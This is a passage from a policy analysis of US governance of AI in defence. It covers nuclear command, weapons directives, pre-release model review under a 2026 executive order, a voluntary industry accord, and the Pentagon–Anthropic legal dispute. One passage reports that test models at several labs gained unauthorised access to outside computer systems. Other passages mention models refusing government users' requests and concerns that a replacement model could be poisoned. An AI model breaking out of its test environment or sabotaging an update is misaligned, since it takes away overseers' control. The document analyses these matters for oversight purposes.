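Suppose warning software mistakes sunlight on clouds for a missile launch, and an officer passes on the alert. A planning tool recommends striking back before the missiles land. The President has a few minutes to decide and gives the order, and crews carry it out. The launch could be a catastrophic mistake and still satisfy all three commitments, because humans took part at every step.

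Shanahan worries most about such indirect influence. People under extreme time pressure tend to trust machines too much, and leaders may not even know that AI shaped the intelligence they receive. The influence could come from a system outside nuclear command, such as Maven or a chatbot that an analyst used to summarise reports. Shanahan wants officials to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options. In September 2025, Shanahan judged that language models were too brittle for this work. The models have improved greatly since, but analysts may be less inclined to check better models.

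Keeping AI out of every part of the system would also have drawbacks. McGuire expects AI to be hugely beneficial for early warning, and Vaddi argues that faster detection could give a president more time and information. A reliable detector might have identified the sunlight correctly. The case for using AI in warning therefore depends on how often it raises false alarms or misses attacks, and on whether crews can check its output against an independent sensor.

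Accounts differ on how far AI has been integrated into nuclear command systems. Shanahan found no evidence that any nuclear state intended to integrate AI directly into these systems. The Federation of American Scientists reports that simpler forms of AI are already used in areas including early-warning sensors. The two may be using different definitions of AI. Scharre and Depp (2026), in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, write that nuclear uses are a lower priority at the Pentagon than planning, intelligence analysis and office work, though some nuclear work continues, including on cybersecurity.

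### How close the rules come to nuclear surety

Directive 3000.09 is the most developed part of US policy on AI assurance because it gives named officials the power to refuse a weapon. Its flow chart includes an instruction not to develop or field a rejected weapon. The testing rules apply regardless of how the Pentagon buys a weapon. Engineers must look for unanticipated behaviour and check after each change that safety features still work. The directive has lasted 14 years under presidents of both parties. Its subject probably helped, because people can picture the danger of a weapon attacking the wrong people more easily than the danger of a flawed summary of a report.

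The directive has no equivalent of the one-in-a-million limit. It requires the services to reduce unintended attacks to "acceptable levels", and explains that this does not mean "never engaging targets". That is reasonable for a weapon, which has to work as well as be safe. The Under Secretary for Research and Engineering is supposed to oversee research towards minimum thresholds of risk and reliability, but the directive sets none.

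The reviewers are also not fully independent, because all of them work for the Pentagon and two of the under secretaries are responsible for developing or buying weapons. The operational test office has a seat on the working group but no vote on approval. The rules for nuclear weapons require the judgment of a second department and regular inspections of the units that hold them, whereas an approved drone must be monitored by the service that owns it, with no fixed date for another outside check.

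Even fewer such rules and procedures apply to AI in nuclear command. The numerical safety limits for warheads cover accidental detonation but not false warnings or bad advice. The Federation of American Scientists proposes a standard risk assessment that would test AI with operators who are tired, distracted or under pressure, and would simulate attacks on the software and its users. The Federation also proposes involving the CDAO in the work of the Nuclear Weapons Council, where defence and energy officials make joint decisions about the arsenal.

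## Government review of frontier models before release

The Pentagon's own rules apply once it starts to develop or buy a system. By then, a frontier model is usually finished and may already be on sale to everyone else. Since 2023 the government has therefore also tried to examine the most capable models before companies release them, mostly through voluntary agreements. In June 2026 Trump signed an order that put the director of the National Security Agency in charge of deciding which models need a closer look. The order states that it creates no licensing requirement.

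### From the AI Safety Institute to CAISI

The Biden administration announced the AI Safety Institute on 1 November 2023, two days after Biden signed Executive Order 14110. It placed the institute in the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a Commerce Department agency that develops measurements and standards and does not regulate companies. The institute could therefore hire people who knew how to design tests, but it had no inspectors and could not require companies to do anything.

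OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first testing agreements in August 2024, giving the US AI Safety Institute access to their major new models before and after release. That November the institute began chairing a cross-agency group called Testing Risks of AI for National Security. Its members included the Pentagon, the National Security Agency, the Department of Homeland Security, and the Department of Energy with ten of its laboratories. The institute needed these agencies because a specialist in language models cannot tell whether an answer about warhead design is correct, and the people who can tell work with classified information.

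In December 2024, for example, American testers worked with the British institute to test OpenAI's o1 model. The Americans gave it 40 publicly available hacking exercises, and it solved 45% of them. The best of the older models used for comparison solved 35%. This comparison helps show how much a new model would add to what hackers can already get. The test had no pass mark, because nobody had decided what score would make a model too dangerous to release.

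Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025 and criticised regulation imposed "under the guise of national security". CAISI still tests whether models could help with cyberattacks or biological and chemical weapons, and it also examines foreign models for hidden malicious behaviour. It has also kept working with developers. In 2025 its staff found two flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent that could have let an attacker take over a user's session, and OpenAI reported fixing them within one business day. On 5 May 2026 the Commerce Department announced new testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026).

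CAISI cannot require a developer to submit a model, hand over its training data or delay a release, and its modest budget and staff limit how much it can test. It can test open models without permission because anyone can download them, and it has evaluated models from the Chinese company DeepSeek this way. The government came closest to compulsion with Executive Order 14110, in which Biden used the Defense Production Act to make developers of the largest models report their safety test results to the Commerce Department. That requirement ended when Trump revoked the order.

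### How Claude Mythos changed the administration's position

Vice President JD Vance dismissed "hand-wringing about safety" at an international AI meeting in February 2025 and argued that those who built the technology would succeed, according to Axios. The administration began to change its mind in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic judged the model too good at hacking to sell to the public, and gave it only to selected organisations so they could secure their own software.

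A model that can find software flaws helps both attackers and defenders, so it matters who gets it first. If a bank gets the model a month before criminals do, its engineers can find and repair a flaw in its payment system that nobody had noticed. If both get the model on the same day, the criminals need to find only one flaw, while the bank has to find and fix all the serious ones. A government that wants to give defenders a head start has to know about the model before its release.

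Mythos was a real advance, though perhaps a narrower one than the alarm implied. Epoch AI, a research group, concluded in June 2026 that Mythos was about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting flaws, but that its practical advantage in finding them was unclear. Axios reported that by early May OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had matched Mythos and Chinese laboratories were racing to do the same. Officials could therefore no longer rely on one developer's caution. Klare writes that Anthropic and the administration first tried to restrict access to Mythos, until it became obvious to experts that other companies had similar capabilities or soon would.

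The episode also put the White House in an awkward position, because the Pentagon had declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk" about two months earlier and White House officials were now drafting guidance to let agencies use the company's new models anyway. Officials were also considering a formal government review of new models. Some preferred that the government get first access to a model without being able to block its release, which is close to what Trump eventually ordered. The White House's cyber office was working on a separate plan for the Pentagon to safety-test models before federal, state and local agencies used them. It is unclear what became of that plan.

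### The order of 2 June 2026

Trump was due to sign the order at a ceremony on 21 May, but the White House postponed the signing over concerns that the order would make US companies less competitive, according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. The May draft would have given the government access to a model for up to 90 days, while some in the industry wanted 14. Trump signed the final version privately on 2 June as Executive Order 14409. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) identifies two notable changes in that version, the reduction to 30 days and a consulting role for the Commerce Secretary.

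The law firm Ropes & Gray describes the process for reviewing models, which has five parts:

1. Within 60 days, agencies develop a classified benchmark of "advanced cyber capabilities" and set the score at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model".
2. A developer may ask the government whether a model it is building is likely to qualify.
3. The director of the National Security Agency decides, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the President's science adviser and the head of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which defends civilian networks.
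4. The developer may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days.
5. The developer and the government choose "trusted partners" who also get the model early, partly so that they can protect critical infrastructure.

The Treasury, the National Security Agency and CISA share the job of building the benchmark, according to McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*.

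The 30 days end when the model goes to the trusted partners, which may be some time before its public release. If a developer planned to give its model to a group of banks on 1 October, officials could start testing it on 1 September. If they found on 29 September that the model could shut down part of the power grid, they could warn the developer and the electricity companies and ask for more time, but the order would not let them require a delay.

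Section 3(c) states that nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The clause reflects a legal limit as well as a political choice. Just Security, an online forum on security law, argues that Trump could lawfully have created such a requirement only by relying on an existing statute, which the order does not do, or by getting a new one from Congress. The clause does not stop Congress from passing such a statute.

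Trump's order has a better way than Biden's of choosing which models to examine. Biden's reporting duty applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, a measure of size that can miss a smaller model that is good at hacking. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* argues that a benchmark that shows when a model has crossed a dangerous threshold is a "sturdier foundation" for review, and that a mandatory system would need one. But the order's benchmark covers only hacking, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would fall below the threshold, even if CAISI was worried about it.

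Secrecy makes sense for a hacking test, but it prevents outsiders from checking whether the threshold is sensible, and a developer may not know beforehand whether its model will cross it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects to accepting high-stakes AI outputs on "institutional faith rather than verifiable evidence". The choice of agency strengthens this concern. The National Security Agency has the expertise to judge hacking tools, but it also breaks into foreign networks, so it has its own uses for early access to a powerful model. The agency is independent of the companies, but it is part of the Pentagon, the government's largest user of AI.

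### Two restricted releases

The government intervened in two releases before the new process was ready. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5, on 9 June. In the same week the government imposed what the Brennan Center (2026) calls a "chaotic federal ban" on foreigners using it. According to the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), the government revoked public access altogether. These may be the same measure, because a company that cannot check its users' nationality may have to cut everyone off. On 26 June OpenAI confirmed that, under pressure from the administration, it would at first release GPT-5.6 only to a limited number of government-vetted organisations, according to Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026).

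In *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*, Reddy writes that the government used the new voluntary system to shape both releases. The government did shape them, but the benchmark and the framework were not due until 1 August, so officials were probably relying on informal pressure and powers they already had.

One of those powers was export control. The restriction on foreign users seems to have relied on the idea of a "deemed export", which treats showing controlled technology to a foreigner as exporting it, even inside the United States. An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog questions whether this works for access to a model. The user might later get a dangerous answer, but that answer does not exist yet, and the Commerce Department's export bureau has said that "potential access" alone is not a release of technology. The department could in principle have put the models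 themselves on its control list, but the category for doing so was to come from a Biden-era rule that Trump's officials had rescinded in May 2025.

The restriction on Fable did not last, and Anthropic released a later version, Fable 5.2, for general use in November. The two cases still show that the government can influence a release, and that companies had no published procedure to follow, including for appeals.

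### The unpublished framework

The White House announced on 3 August that it had finished the voluntary framework on time. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. Trump's order classifies the benchmark and its threshold but not the framework, so many people expected to read it. An official told Axios, in *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), that "just because things are unclassified" did not mean officials would "broadcast them to everyone". Forlini (2026) reported that officials went through the framework with a group of companies in Washington the next day.

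What is known comes mainly from people briefed on that meeting, who spoke to reporters for Axios' *Scoop* (2026):

- A covered model is closed, state of the art and a risk to national security. The framework does not clearly define the last two conditions.
- Open models are outside the framework, which also states that nothing in it restricts them after release.
- During the review the model stays in a high-security environment, with detailed logs of who uses it and limits on employees' access.
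- Officials from several agencies take part, so no single office runs the review.

Officials also encouraged companies to submit models that were nearly ready for release. This makes the results more relevant, since later training can change what a model does, but it leaves little time to fix a serious problem. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, interprets the limits on employees as applying to the company's own staff. If so, the framework addresses the risks of a company using a powerful model internally before release, which many earlier proposals did not cover. But it would do so for at most 30 days, and a laboratory may use a model internally for months before that.

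The weakest part of the design is that it excludes open models. A company can withdraw a closed model or block a dangerous user, but nobody can recall an open model once people have copied it, so a review could keep it out of circulation only before release. Including open models would have only partly solved the problem, because Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba make many of the best ones and would be unlikely to submit them to a US intelligence agency. But US companies release open models too. Memorandum 11 encourages national security agencies to adapt open-source products, so a model could enter military use without ever having been eligible for the review.

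Critics with different views on regulation object to the review framework's secrecy. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants enforceable rules, said in a post on X quoted by Nolan that a rulebook "doesn't work" if only technology companies know its contents. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who is wary of regulation, called the arrangement a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime". Smaller companies worry that customers will prefer models that look government-approved. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that a coalition of groups from the left and right has asked the White House to publish the framework. The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) noted that outsiders did not know which models it covered or whether it stopped developers from sharing them with foreign governments.

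The administration had less reason to keep the framework secret than to keep the benchmark secret, because knowing who qualifies for a review, who conducts it and how a company can object would not help anyone attack a computer network.

Over the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each disclosed that models undergoing tests had gained unauthorised access to outside computer systems. *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reported on 5 August that officials responded by working with the companies on undisclosed safety measures. Lawmakers criticised the administration's strategy as "ad-hoc". Their criticism had merit, because in the nine weeks since signing the order the administration had restricted one model, pressed a second company to limit another, and completed a framework that it would not publish. Officials could reply that the incidents were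 new and that responding quickly mattered more than following an orderly process. That defence fits the first few weeks better than the later ones, since a public procedure would also have helped companies respond quickly.

### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX's xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Microsoft, which had agreed in May to let the Commerce Department test its models, did not sign. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI in general (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*), so the accord is not limited to future AI that outperforms people at everything.

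The accord deals with how companies control their own models, whereas the June order deals with what the government may see. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control. They cover a model's capabilities, including in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and whether it pursues the goals its developers intended (alignment). Companies should also ensure that their models do not hack or enter computer systems in unintended ways, the problem the summer's incidents exposed.

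The accord set no dates. The companies agreed to some dates at a 3 December meeting with the administration's AI task force, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post.

| Layer of control | What the companies promised on 3 December |
|---|---|
| Internal controls during training and deployment | Announce a plan and timetable by 31 December 2026, and have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 |
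| An internal team that checks whether the controls work | Form the team by 31 December 2026 |
| An independent outside auditor or evaluator | Hire one by 31 December 2026 |
| An independent committee of the board | Aim to hold a meeting on compliance by 31 January 2027 |

The companies have to hire auditors a month before they have minimum standards to audit, which is an odd order. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. Each company also writes its own standards and chooses its own auditor. The auditors report to the board committee, and in Mascellino's account nothing obliges them to report to the government. Financial auditors are also paid by the companies they check, but the law and professional bodies decide what they must examine. AI auditors have no such common rules yet,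 though the companies agreed to meet regularly to develop shared standards, which could eventually supply some.

Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the industry's "self-policing". The accord creates no legal duties, although it says laws or regulations may later make sense. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that the signatories and the administration read it differently. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called it only "a start". David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, credited Trump's leadership with getting companies to accept responsibility for safety. Vance argued for working with AI companies instead of regulating them, according to Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*.

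The task force gives the accord some political weight. In early October, Trump put Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, and Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), in charge of it (Ruberry, *Trump unveils AI task force*, 2026). Its other leaders include Emil Michael, who became the Pentagon's head of research and engineering in 2025. The task force had 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI (Deccan Chronicle, *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'*, 2026), so its report should arrive around the start of February 2027. By then it should be clear whether the companies have met their first deadlines. The FTC can already act against companies that deceive their customers, so a firm might face some legal risk if it falsely advertised its compliance, but probably not if it missed a deadline and admitted it.

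### Can voluntary review stop a dangerous release?

The administration produced a voluntary review framework in two months, while Congress may need years to pass a law. CAISI's work on ChatGPT Agent shows how fast a willing company can fix a fault. Willing companies may also give better access. A law can force a developer to hand over a model, but testers learn more when the developer's engineers explain how it works and help them get the best performance from it. In May, sources at leading companies told Axios that they wanted to work with the government to get defensive tools to network defenders. They also hoped to avoid harsher rules, which suggests that some of the cooperation depends on a credible threat of regulation.

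The review is weakest when a company and the government disagree. Thirty days is a long time in an industry that releases new models every few weeks, and a developer that submits its model may lose customers to one that does not. Under that pressure, a developer could skip the review, submit the model too late for thorough testing, or release it despite a warning. Representative Don Beyer, who co-chairs the congressional AI caucus, objected that companies could still release powerful models under the order, according to JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models* (2026). In nuclear surety, by contrast, a weapon cannot enter service until the responsible officials certify it.

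Other critics make a seemingly opposite complaint. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the framework "voluntary" in name only, and the Foundation for American Innovation, which is much friendlier to the technology industry, had warned of the same thing when Trump signed the order. Both complaints are justified, because the government has no clear legal power to stop a dangerous release but has enough informal influence to delay or narrow one. That influence is a poor substitute for legal power, because it works best on companies that want federal contracts or goodwill, and officials can use it to restrict a safe model as easily as a dangerous one. A company that thinks it has been treated unfairly has no published standard to cite.

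This arrangement could be temporary. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) suggests that the framework could become the basis for more substantial federal oversight, and Ropes & Gray expects wide participation could make it an informal standard. Bills in Congress would make some form of review mandatory. Representative Lori Trahan, who co-sponsors one of them, wants a civilian agency to run the reviews so that the public can question its decisions. A law could keep the classified benchmark while adding a published procedure, a deadline for the government's decision and a right of appeal. It would also settle who can halt a release, which the June order leaves to the developer.

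### What a hacking test leaves out

Even a mandatory review of this kind would give the Pentagon little evidence about whether a model was fit for military use. The benchmark measures whether a model can do something dangerous, not whether it will do something useful almost every time, which is what a military user needs to know.

Showing that a model has an ability takes less evidence than showing that it is reliable. If a model breaks into a test network in one attempt out of 20, a tester who gives it 100 independent attempts has a 99.4% chance of seeing at least one success (1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰), and one success is enough to show that the ability exists. If the same model makes a serious mistake in one supply plan out of 20, its 95% success rate is far too low for a unit that depends on the plans for fuel. Showing with 95% confidence that serious mistakes occur in fewer than one plan in 1,000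 would take about 3,000 independent plans without a serious mistake. The June order does not call for tests like these.

A model's designation also does not measure its overall quality. A covered frontier model is good at hacking, but it may be excellent or mediocre at summarising intelligence. The tank-finder would never reach the threshold because it cannot hack, yet it could still mistake an ambulance for a tank. Most drone software is likewise too specialised to interest the National Security Agency's reviewers, and its safety depends on the Pentagon's own testing.

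The reviews could still supply part of the evidence. An AI agent on a military network might have access to files, passwords and other programs, and its users would want to know how much damage it could do if it exceeded its instructions or an enemy took control of it. A high score on the hacking benchmark would be a reason to give it fewer permissions. The accord's internal controls are even closer to safety as the term is used for weapons, because they concern unintended behaviour. An assurance case for a military agent could include the claim that the agent stays within the systems it is permitted to use, supported by an outside auditor's report. The Pentagon would have to ask for that report in its contracts, since the accord does not entitle it to one.

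## The dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic over limits on use

A contract can forbid uses for which the supplier thinks a model is unfit, as well as require evidence that the model is safe. In February 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic disagreed over two such limits, on lethal autonomous weapons and on mass surveillance of Americans, and the Pentagon labelled the company a "supply chain risk". Two federal courts have since reached different conclusions about whether the Pentagon acted lawfully. In early December the Pentagon could still exclude Anthropic's Claude models from its own work, civilian agencies could still use them, and Anthropic was waiting to hear whether the full appeals court would reconsider.

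### From a $200 million agreement to an ultimatum

The fullest account of the dispute is the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in March 2025 the Pentagon began using Claude Gov, a version for national security customers. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. In July 2025 the CDAO awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for military users were looser than its commercial terms. For example, they allowed offensive cyber operations. But they always contained the two limits, which officials had not treated as a security risk.

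The dispute began in autumn 2025, when the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two. Dario Amodei and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, exchanged draft wording by email for three months. Meanwhile, Hegseth's January strategy required an "any lawful use" clause in every Pentagon contract for AI services.

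On 24 February Hegseth met Anthropic's leaders. He called Claude's capabilities "exquisite" and their concerns "understandable", then gave them until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If they refused, he would designate the company a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits. The two threats are hard to reconcile, since together they imply that Anthropic is both dangerous and indispensable. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February.

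More than an hour before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced that no military contractor "may conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". He signed the formal designation on 3 March. The next morning Michael sent Amodei new contract wording with the comment "I think we are very close here". They did not reach a deal, and on 9 March Anthropic sued in two courts.

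### What the legal tools do

A usage policy binds a customer like any other contract term. The Pentagon got Claude through contractors and cloud platforms, which had agreed to Anthropic's policy. A supplier can complain, sue or stop supplying if it learns of a breach, but Anthropic could not see the Pentagon's prompts and had no technical means of enforcing the policy. As a separate safeguard, Anthropic trains Claude to refuse some tasks, such as helping to make biological weapons, whatever the contract permits.

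The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the President require companies to accept orders for national defence and fill them ahead of other customers' orders. It is much less clear that the President can use it to rewrite a supplier's terms or make a developer retrain a model. The regulations allow a supplier to reject an order if the buyer will not meet its regular terms of sale, so a court might have had to decide whether a usage policy is one of those terms. Hegseth did not carry out his threat to use the Act, and the question remains open.

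A supply chain risk designation excludes a supplier from certain government work. Congress designed the power for cases such as a foreign intelligence service hiding malicious code in network equipment. Hegseth used two statutes, and the differences between them mattered in court.

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | NDAA for fiscal year 2011 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
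| Who may pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage a system, add malicious functions or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage a product, add malicious functions, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" it |
| What the Pentagon may do | Exclude the supplier from national security systems | Bar contracts with the supplier, and subcontracts that use it for the Pentagon's work |
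| Main safeguards | A finding that milder measures are not reasonably available, explained to Congress | The same finding, and a chance for the supplier to respond, which officials can delay if the threat is urgent |
| Ruling | Unlawful (California, 27 August) | Lawful (D.C. Circuit, 25 September) |

Hegseth's order that contractors cut all commercial ties with Anthropic went further than a designation allows. The government's lawyers conceded that the order had no basis in statute.

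### Why two courts disagreed

Michael's memorandum justifying the designation warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. The California judge found that it could not. A deployed Claude model is static and Anthropic cannot access it. To change it, the company has to train a replacement, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers test before use. The government then argued that Anthropic might poison the replacement. Its lawyers also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, so the case against Anthropic in particular depended on whether the company could be trusted. The judge concluded that officials distrusted Anthropic mainly because it had criticised them in public, and that punishing it for this violated the First Amendment. She also read § 3252 as covering covert sabotage, not openly declared contract terms.

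In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), two of the three judges found the Pentagon's fear reasonable. They noted that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. A dispute had also arisen over whether Anthropic's terms barred the use of Claude in a current military operation. In their view, the Pentagon excluded Anthropic for refusing a term the Pentagon considered essential, not for its opinions. Judge Karen Henderson dissented. At the May hearing, she had called the Pentagon's conduct "spectacular overreach", according to Whitford (2026) in *US panel weighs if Anthropic risk finding within bounds or ‘spectacular overreach’*.

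The two readings of the statutes are compatible, because "any person" is broader than "an adversary". The courts' views of the Pentagon's motive are much harder to reconcile. The evidence of a threat also looks thin in the California record. The refusals it describes happened at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the commercial model rather than Claude Gov, and Anthropic helped to fix the problem. The dispute over the military operation began when an unnamed Anthropic executive questioned a use of Claude in conversation with a contractor, and Amodei later told the Pentagon that the company had no objection. But the appeals judges asked whether the Pentagon had enough support for a national security judgment, which did not require them to find sabotage likely. Courts give the government broad discretion on such judgments, particularly in wartime. In April the same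 panel had refused to suspend the designation. It weighed the "risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference during an active conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, objects that the majority relied on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling even though Congress's words pointed to different threats. The majority's reading could apply to any leading developer, because they all train their models to refuse some requests and an official who distrusted one of them could make a similar case against it.

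On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the court to agree because it has reversed rulings favouring the executive in three major cases since 2018. By early December the court had apparently not decided. Until it does, the Pentagon can keep removing Claude from its systems and barring it from defence work, as Huamani reported in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026). It is unclear whether the government has appealed against the August judgment.

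### Who decides, and whether the system works

The Pentagon's main argument is about authority. Voters choose the President, Congress writes the laws, and commanders answer to both, whereas Amodei answers to Anthropic's board and investors. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, wrote in a post quoted by MeriTalk that operational control belongs to the President and the department, "not a tech company". The argument is also practical. Michael said that in December 2025 Anthropic offered exceptions to its limits if officials called to ask for them in real time. A commander with missiles on the way cannot phone a supplier. If five suppliers each set their own limits, headquarters staff would also have to remember what each model was allowed to do.

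Anthropic accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions, and offered to help it move to another supplier. It objected to autonomous weapons largely because Claude was not yet reliable enough, given the harm a mistake could cause. On surveillance, it argued that AI makes things possible that "existing law was not written to address". For example, an agency might lawfully hold scattered records on millions of people but lack the staff to combine them, which a model could do in days.

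Whether a supplier should have a veto is a separate question from whether its model is reliable. The Pentagon can be right that a supplier should have no veto even if Anthropic is right that its model would sometimes attack an ambulance. Suppose the Army wanted Claude to choose targets for the drone that hunts tanks in a valley. Directive 3000.09 would normally require senior officials to see test results before the Army fielded the weapon, and they could reject it on the same grounds as Anthropic. That would deal with the reliability problem without giving a company a say in operations. Anthropic could reply that officials can waive those reviews and have no minimum standard of reliability to apply. Neither court had to decide whether Claude was good enough to control a weapon.

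Surveillance is different because a more reliable model makes the problem worse. No test could show that it had become acceptable for the government to compile files on millions of Americans. That is a question about what the law should allow. The Pentagon's argument that elected officials should answer such questions is strongest here, provided that they do answer them. Anthropic's case was partly technical, but it also told the Pentagon that dropping the limits would "contradict our deeply held values". A company's values are a weaker reason than its test results for the military to accept a restriction.

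A limit based on reliability should end once the model is reliable enough, so the two sides could in principle have replaced the flat prohibition on weapons with an agreed test and passing score.

### New buying rules and other developers' terms

Klare sees Memorandum 11's clause on ending suppliers' contracts as an attempt to prevent another such dispute. Ending a contract is a more proportionate response than a designation because it does not label the supplier a security threat. The clause still concerns only the supplier's behaviour, so it would not apply to a compliant company with an unreliable model.

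The Pentagon's newest buying guidance deals with what models say. On 20 October John Tenaglia, who heads its contracting policy, sent acquisition leaders a memorandum on the "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality" that Trump had required of language models in 2025. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*, reports that compliance with the White House's requirements is mandatory, though components may adapt the Pentagon's wording to the risk of each purchase. Officials get three templates:

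- a memorandum for choosing what the supplier must disclose;
- wording for solicitations, listing the documents that bidders have to provide;
- clauses for the contract itself.

Trump's order is partly relevant to assurance because it requires models to answer factual questions truthfully and to acknowledge uncertainty where information is incomplete, and an intelligence analyst needs both. But a truthful, neutral model can still miscalculate how much fuel a convoy needs. Air Force staff had complained to GAO that suppliers disclosed too little about their models. The order's templates may prove more useful than the requirements they now cover, because they could just as easily require suppliers to disclose error rates and known failures. One obstacle, which Tenaglia's guidance acknowledges, is that a reseller usually knows less about a model than its developer does.

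Much less is known about the terms other developers accepted. Hegseth told Anthropic in February that the Pentagon had many other suppliers that had never raised such concerns. OpenAI announced a Pentagon deal within hours of the Pentagon's break with Anthropic, reportedly with an agreed "safety layer". Amodei called this "safety theater" in a leaked internal memo, but he was judging a competitor at a difficult time for Anthropic. The full contracts with OpenAI, Google and xAI do not appear to be public, so outsiders cannot tell whether they contain similar limits, rely on technical safeguards or repeat the "any lawful use" clause. Some OpenAI and Google employees supported Anthropic in court in a personal capacity.

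### Safety rules that exist only in a contract

Both of Anthropic's limits applied for about two years, and in that time almost nobody could have checked whether the Pentagon was following them. Anthropic could not see how the military used Claude, and the Pentagon, which could, had no duty to report to anyone outside. A soldier or citizen harmed by a breach would probably have had no claim, because they were not a party to the contract.

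Enforcement was just as weak. Anthropic's only real power was to refuse new terms, and when it did, it lost its place in the Pentagon's supply chain. The Pentagon treated this refusal as a threat to security, whereas a nuclear contractor's refusal to do unsafe work is part of the safety system. Nuclear contractors' refusals, however, concern particular operations and not the President's choice of missions.

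On 5 March the Pentagon's chief information officer gave components 180 days to remove Anthropic's products. The instruction did not extend the company's two limits on use to replacement models. By April the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, was reportedly using Anthropic's Mythos model while the Pentagon argued in court that the company could not be trusted.

*What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*, written by lawyers for Law360, advises defence contractors to consider whether to drop Anthropic's products entirely. *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from the technology trade association CCIA, warns that the ruling leaves contractors unsure what counts as a risk. Seeing this, a developer that doubts its model is ready for some military task has a commercial reason to keep quiet. The Pentagon could make such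 silence less likely by requiring suppliers to report known weaknesses and promising not to penalise them for it. Limits on use are harder to secure through Pentagon commitments, since the next Secretary could drop them from the next contract. Only Congress could make them bind the Pentagon whichever company supplied the model.

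## What Congress has enacted and proposed

Congress has ordered the Pentagon to write standards for AI and to report on its use of autonomous weapons, but it has enacted very few limits on what the armed forces may do with AI. The NDAA for fiscal year 2027 could add some. In June 2026 a Senate committee approved rules that would require human supervision of autonomous weapons and forbid letting AI decide whether to launch nuclear weapons. On 8 December the House Armed Services Committee released a compromise version of the act, which neither chamber had passed by the end of that day.

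### Why AI rules go into the defence bill

Congress has passed an NDAA every year since 1961 (Smith, 2026, *HASC Releases Final FY2027 NDAA*). Few other bills are as certain to pass, so lawmakers try to attach AI bills that might never get a vote on their own. According to Lawfare, most successful federal lawmaking on AI since late 2022 has happened this way. Lawmakers used the defence bill similarly before AI. For example, the Nunn-Lugar programme, which helped secure and dismantle weapons in the former Soviet Union, began as a proposed amendment to it (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026, *The NDAA*). In the act for 2019, Congress effectively banned the government from using equipment from Huawei and certain other Chinese firms.

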